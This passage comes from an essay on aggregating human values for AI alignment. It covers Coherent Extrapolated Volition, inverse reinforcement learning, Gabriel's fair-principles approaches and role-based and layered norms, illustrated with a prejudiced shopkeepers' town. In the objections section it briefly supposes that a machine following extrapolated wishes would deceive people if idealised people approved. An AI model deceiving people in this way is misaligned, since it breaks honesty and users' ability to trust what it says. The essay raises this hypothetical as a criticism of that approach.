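Yudkowsky expects some agreement partly because hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Suppose two hostile groups have 100 members each. In each group, 90 people wish their own side well (+1) and the other side ill (−1), and 10 wish both sides well (+1 each). The total for each side is 90 − 90 + 20 = +20, so the 20 people who wish both sides well decide the result.

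This works only if the groups are about the same size. If one group has 150 people and the other has 50, and 10% of the people in each are kind, the total for the smaller group is 45 − 135 + 20 = −70. The minority would then depend on extrapolation to remove the majority's hatred, which it might do if the hatred rests on false beliefs or is something people wish they didn't feel.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that if only 20% of people turned out to be kind even after extrapolation, the other 80% could vote to exclude them from later decisions. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also thought that a programmer who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. The only safeguard he would allow was a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can answer only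 yes or no.

### Could a machine infer this from behaviour?

Nobody has ever observed a person who knows everything relevant and has thought it all through, so IRL has no demonstrations of idealised behaviour to learn from, but it might still help with part of the problem. Suppose Fred chooses box A because he thinks it contains the diamond, which is actually in box B. A machine that models his beliefs separately from his wishes can infer that he wants the diamond and calculate that he would choose box B if he knew where it was. Evans and colleagues' model of the walker and the closed noodle shop separates beliefs from wishes in this way.

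The other conditions change different parts of the model:

| Condition | What the machine has to change | Could IRL supply the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Beliefs | Yes, if it has separated beliefs from wishes |
| Thought faster | The planner, which turns wishes into actions | Yes, if it has separated the planner from wishes |
| Were more like the people they wish they were | The wishes themselves | No |
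| Had grown up further together | Everyone's wishes, and how people influence each other | No |

Even in the first two rows, the machine needs a normative assumption to tell a person's mistakes from her wishes, as Mindermann and Armstrong showed. In the last two rows, it also needs information about how the reward function would change, which standard IRL assumes is fixed.

Fred's actions alone don't show what he would endorse. Suppose a second man hates Steve just as much and has made the same preparations, but has no objection to killing out of hatred. IRL would infer the same reward function for both men because they have behaved identically, but only Fred would give up the plan on reflection. Yudkowsky was thinking of a detailed model of each person's mind, as he said when somebody asked whether the method would treat past and present people as data and extend the trends.

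A machine could perhaps learn from people who have changed. For example, it could use records of shopkeepers who left the town and gave up their prejudice to predict how those who stayed would change if they saw more of the world. But people who leave may have been more open-minded to begin with. There will also be records of newcomers who picked up the prejudice and are glad they did. The machine can predict both changes, but somebody has to decide which one counts as maturing.

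Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point. A machine might work out what someone would want if she were better informed or thought harder. But people's values also drift, or adapt to oppressive surroundings, and some people deliberately take up a new way of life. In these cases, the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones.

Builders could check the easier predictions by giving volunteers good information and a month to think, then comparing their conclusions with the machine's forecasts. They couldn't check a prediction of what somebody would think after another fifty years of growing up. The machine would also have to inform the volunteers without steering them, which is hard if people partly form their preferences through interaction, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues. The paper also points out that people have preferences at several levels, from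 passing wishes to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which level should have authority.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task is to find fair principles for people who will continue to disagree, rather than the true theory of morality. Even if somebody discovered the true theory, evidence and argument might not persuade everyone else, and building it into powerful machines would then impose it on people who reject it. But people who disagree about morality in general may still agree on principles for something specific, such as AI. Gabriel described three ways to look for such principles, and each would treat the shopkeepers' town differently.

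The first is to look for principles that people already share, though perhaps for different reasons. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. John Rawls called this kind of agreement an "overlapping consensus". Gabriel wanted a global consensus as well as national ones, because a practice can be oppressive even if most people in a society support it.

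If the townspeople beat members of the minority, a machine following this consensus would refuse to help, however popular the beatings were. It is less clear what the machine should do about shops that turn the minority away. Gabriel notes that people widely accept rights against being harmed but agree much less about rights to goods and services. Human rights also mainly cover how states treat people, so somebody would have to work out what they require of a machine that serves a private shop.

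His second way is Rawls's "veil of ignorance". People choose principles without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs, so nobody can tailor the rules to their own advantage. Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the town, and the norm is worth −20 to each of its members and 1 to everyone else. Someone behind the veil can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 from the norm, so she would reject it.

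If each member of the minority loses only 5 under the norm, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, and someone who maximises her expected value would accept the norm. Someone who cares most about the worst-off would still reject it. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil might favour principles that put the worst-off first. The minority's protection therefore depends partly on how much risk we assume people behind the veil would take.

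The third way, social choice, combines people's actual views, by adding them up or by voting after discussion. If 90% of the residents sincerely want the norm, it will win a local vote. If they follow it only because they fear their neighbours, a secret ballot could end it, since nobody could punish them for their votes. A vote that included people outside the town might also reject the norm. Gabriel values voting because it can give principles legitimacy, but he recognises that someone must first decide who votes, and whether to represent individuals or states.

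### Norms that fit a system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences, whether one user's or all of humanity's. They argue that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence but a poor target. They propose that each system follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those norms. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

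In their view, developers already do something like this without describing it that way, because raters who apply a developer's criteria show what a standard such as "harmless" means, not what they want themselves. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their critique and adds that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when developers set out to include diverse views.

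Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several standards for a good assistant. It stays uncertain about what its user wants, and doesn't assume that her preferences in one part of life apply to another. If she faces a hard choice between careers, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It lets her values change without manipulating them. If she wants to hurt somebody out of anger, it may try to talk her out of it, and may refuse to do the harm itself if she asks.

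This avoids much of CEV's difficulty. The assistant doesn't have to predict who its user will become, because it can follow the norms for how to treat her while she works that out. The norms also limit what it may do to other people on her behalf, so it can take strangers into account without adding up everyone's utility.

When many people have a stake, the majority doesn't automatically decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, but copyright holders might still have a veto. Similarly, a developer who wants to know whether an insult is harmful could ask the people it targets, who probably know more about its effects.

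In the shopkeepers' town, negotiations over a machine that serves in shops would have to include the customers it might turn away. What those customers could obtain depends on the theory of agreement. Some theories require only that everyone gains compared with a fair starting position. If the negotiators wrongly treated the present situation as fair, customers whom no shop will serve might accept separate opening hours as an improvement. Other theories require a standard that nobody could reasonably reject, and the customers could reject separate hours on the ground that shops should treat them as equals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards the stricter theories but leave the details open.

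They also discuss what to do if the parties can't agree. A system could follow the norms that people would have agreed on if they had negotiated. Where a system hardly affects anyone else, each party can use its own. If one party's system seriously harms others, they hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They argue that agreeing on norms should still be easier than agreeing on one scale for ranking every possible outcome. This is plausible, but in the shopkeepers' town the harm to others is serious, and the majority may see no reason to negotiate.

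### Global and local norms

Not every norm needs the agreement of the whole world. SCAI's *Values & Norms To Align AI*, a document from a conference series in Singapore, proposes three layers:

| Who decides | What they decide | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world | Minimal norms, including which highly capable systems nobody may build | Basic human rights |
| States, or blocs such as the EU | More substantial requirements | Civil and political rights |
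| Individuals, groups and companies | Everything else, including what good behaviour looks like beyond the minimum | Personal virtues such as honesty and loyalty |

This leaves room for local customs. A machine could learn one country's rules of politeness without applying them elsewhere, while the global layer would stop it from learning to help with a massacre anywhere.

The layers protect the minority customers only if somebody puts the rule against discrimination high enough. If it is a national rule, the town can't override it. If the whole country shares the town's prejudice, only a global rule will help, and governments may have agreed to keep the global layer small. SCAI notes that the ways people make collective decisions are often compromised, and suggests that AI could support public deliberation as long as it doesn't replace politics.

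### Objections and replies

Critics of idealisation worry that designers will smuggle in their own values. Somebody has to define what it means to know more or think better, and the definition can affect the answer. One designer might have the machine tell a simulated shopkeeper first about the customers' humiliation, while another might start with the town's history of conflict. She could reach different conclusions even if everything she was told was true. Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions might lead to different results, each of which people would endorse by its own standard. He replies that anyone who finds a result horrible is making a human judgement, which extrapolation is supposed to include, but that judgement is only one among billions and may be outweighed.

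*Position* (2026) makes the related objection that CEV has no standard of correctness beyond what idealised people would want. If those people would approve of some kindly deception, a machine following CEV would deceive. *Position* therefore proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even idealised wishes couldn't override. It argues that these make almost any goal easier to achieve, which gives people with very different values a reason to accept the floor. Developers can also check a machine's accuracy today. But a machine could meet all four requirements and still turn customers away, so the floor alone wouldn't protect the minority.

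*Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner of its own approach, which aims to help people flourish, but it doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It expects many actors to pursue different goals, and focuses on benefits during the development and use of AI. Developers therefore don't need to predict humanity's final wishes, though they still need some idea of what flourishing is.

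Fair procedures also need someone to draw up a first list of participants before people can vote or negotiate over whom to include. Yudkowsky proposed starting with all living people and letting them decide later whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. He preferred one collective decision to separate wishes for each person because a collective could choose to hand power to individuals, but separate individuals couldn't change the basic rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start with the people a system affects, which suits a shop or a hospital better. But people can dispute who is affected, since the bigoted shopkeeper will say that serving everyone affects him too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that fair agreement also requires political institutions through which people can make their interests count.

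Any consensus that emerges may be thin. Jobin and colleagues, who analysed 84 documents on AI ethics in 2019, found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them. Gabriel notes that "fairness" might mean only unbiased procedures, or also cover who ends up better off. Industry wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. SCAI's layers partly address the thin consensus, because the global norms can be few if states and communities add more. But agreeing on a word like "fairness" doesn't protect anyone until people also agree on some of the cases it covers.

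People can also agree on something that is wrong. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so a fair-minded negotiation among them might have banned it. CEV is meant to find such mistakes in advance, but the further it departs from people's present views, the less they can check its conclusions. Gabriel also warns against tying AI closely to present morality, and wants any procedure to account for the possibility of widespread moral error. SCAI recommends revisiting some norms regularly, which lets people correct a mistake once enough of them have recognised it, though it can keep harming people until then.
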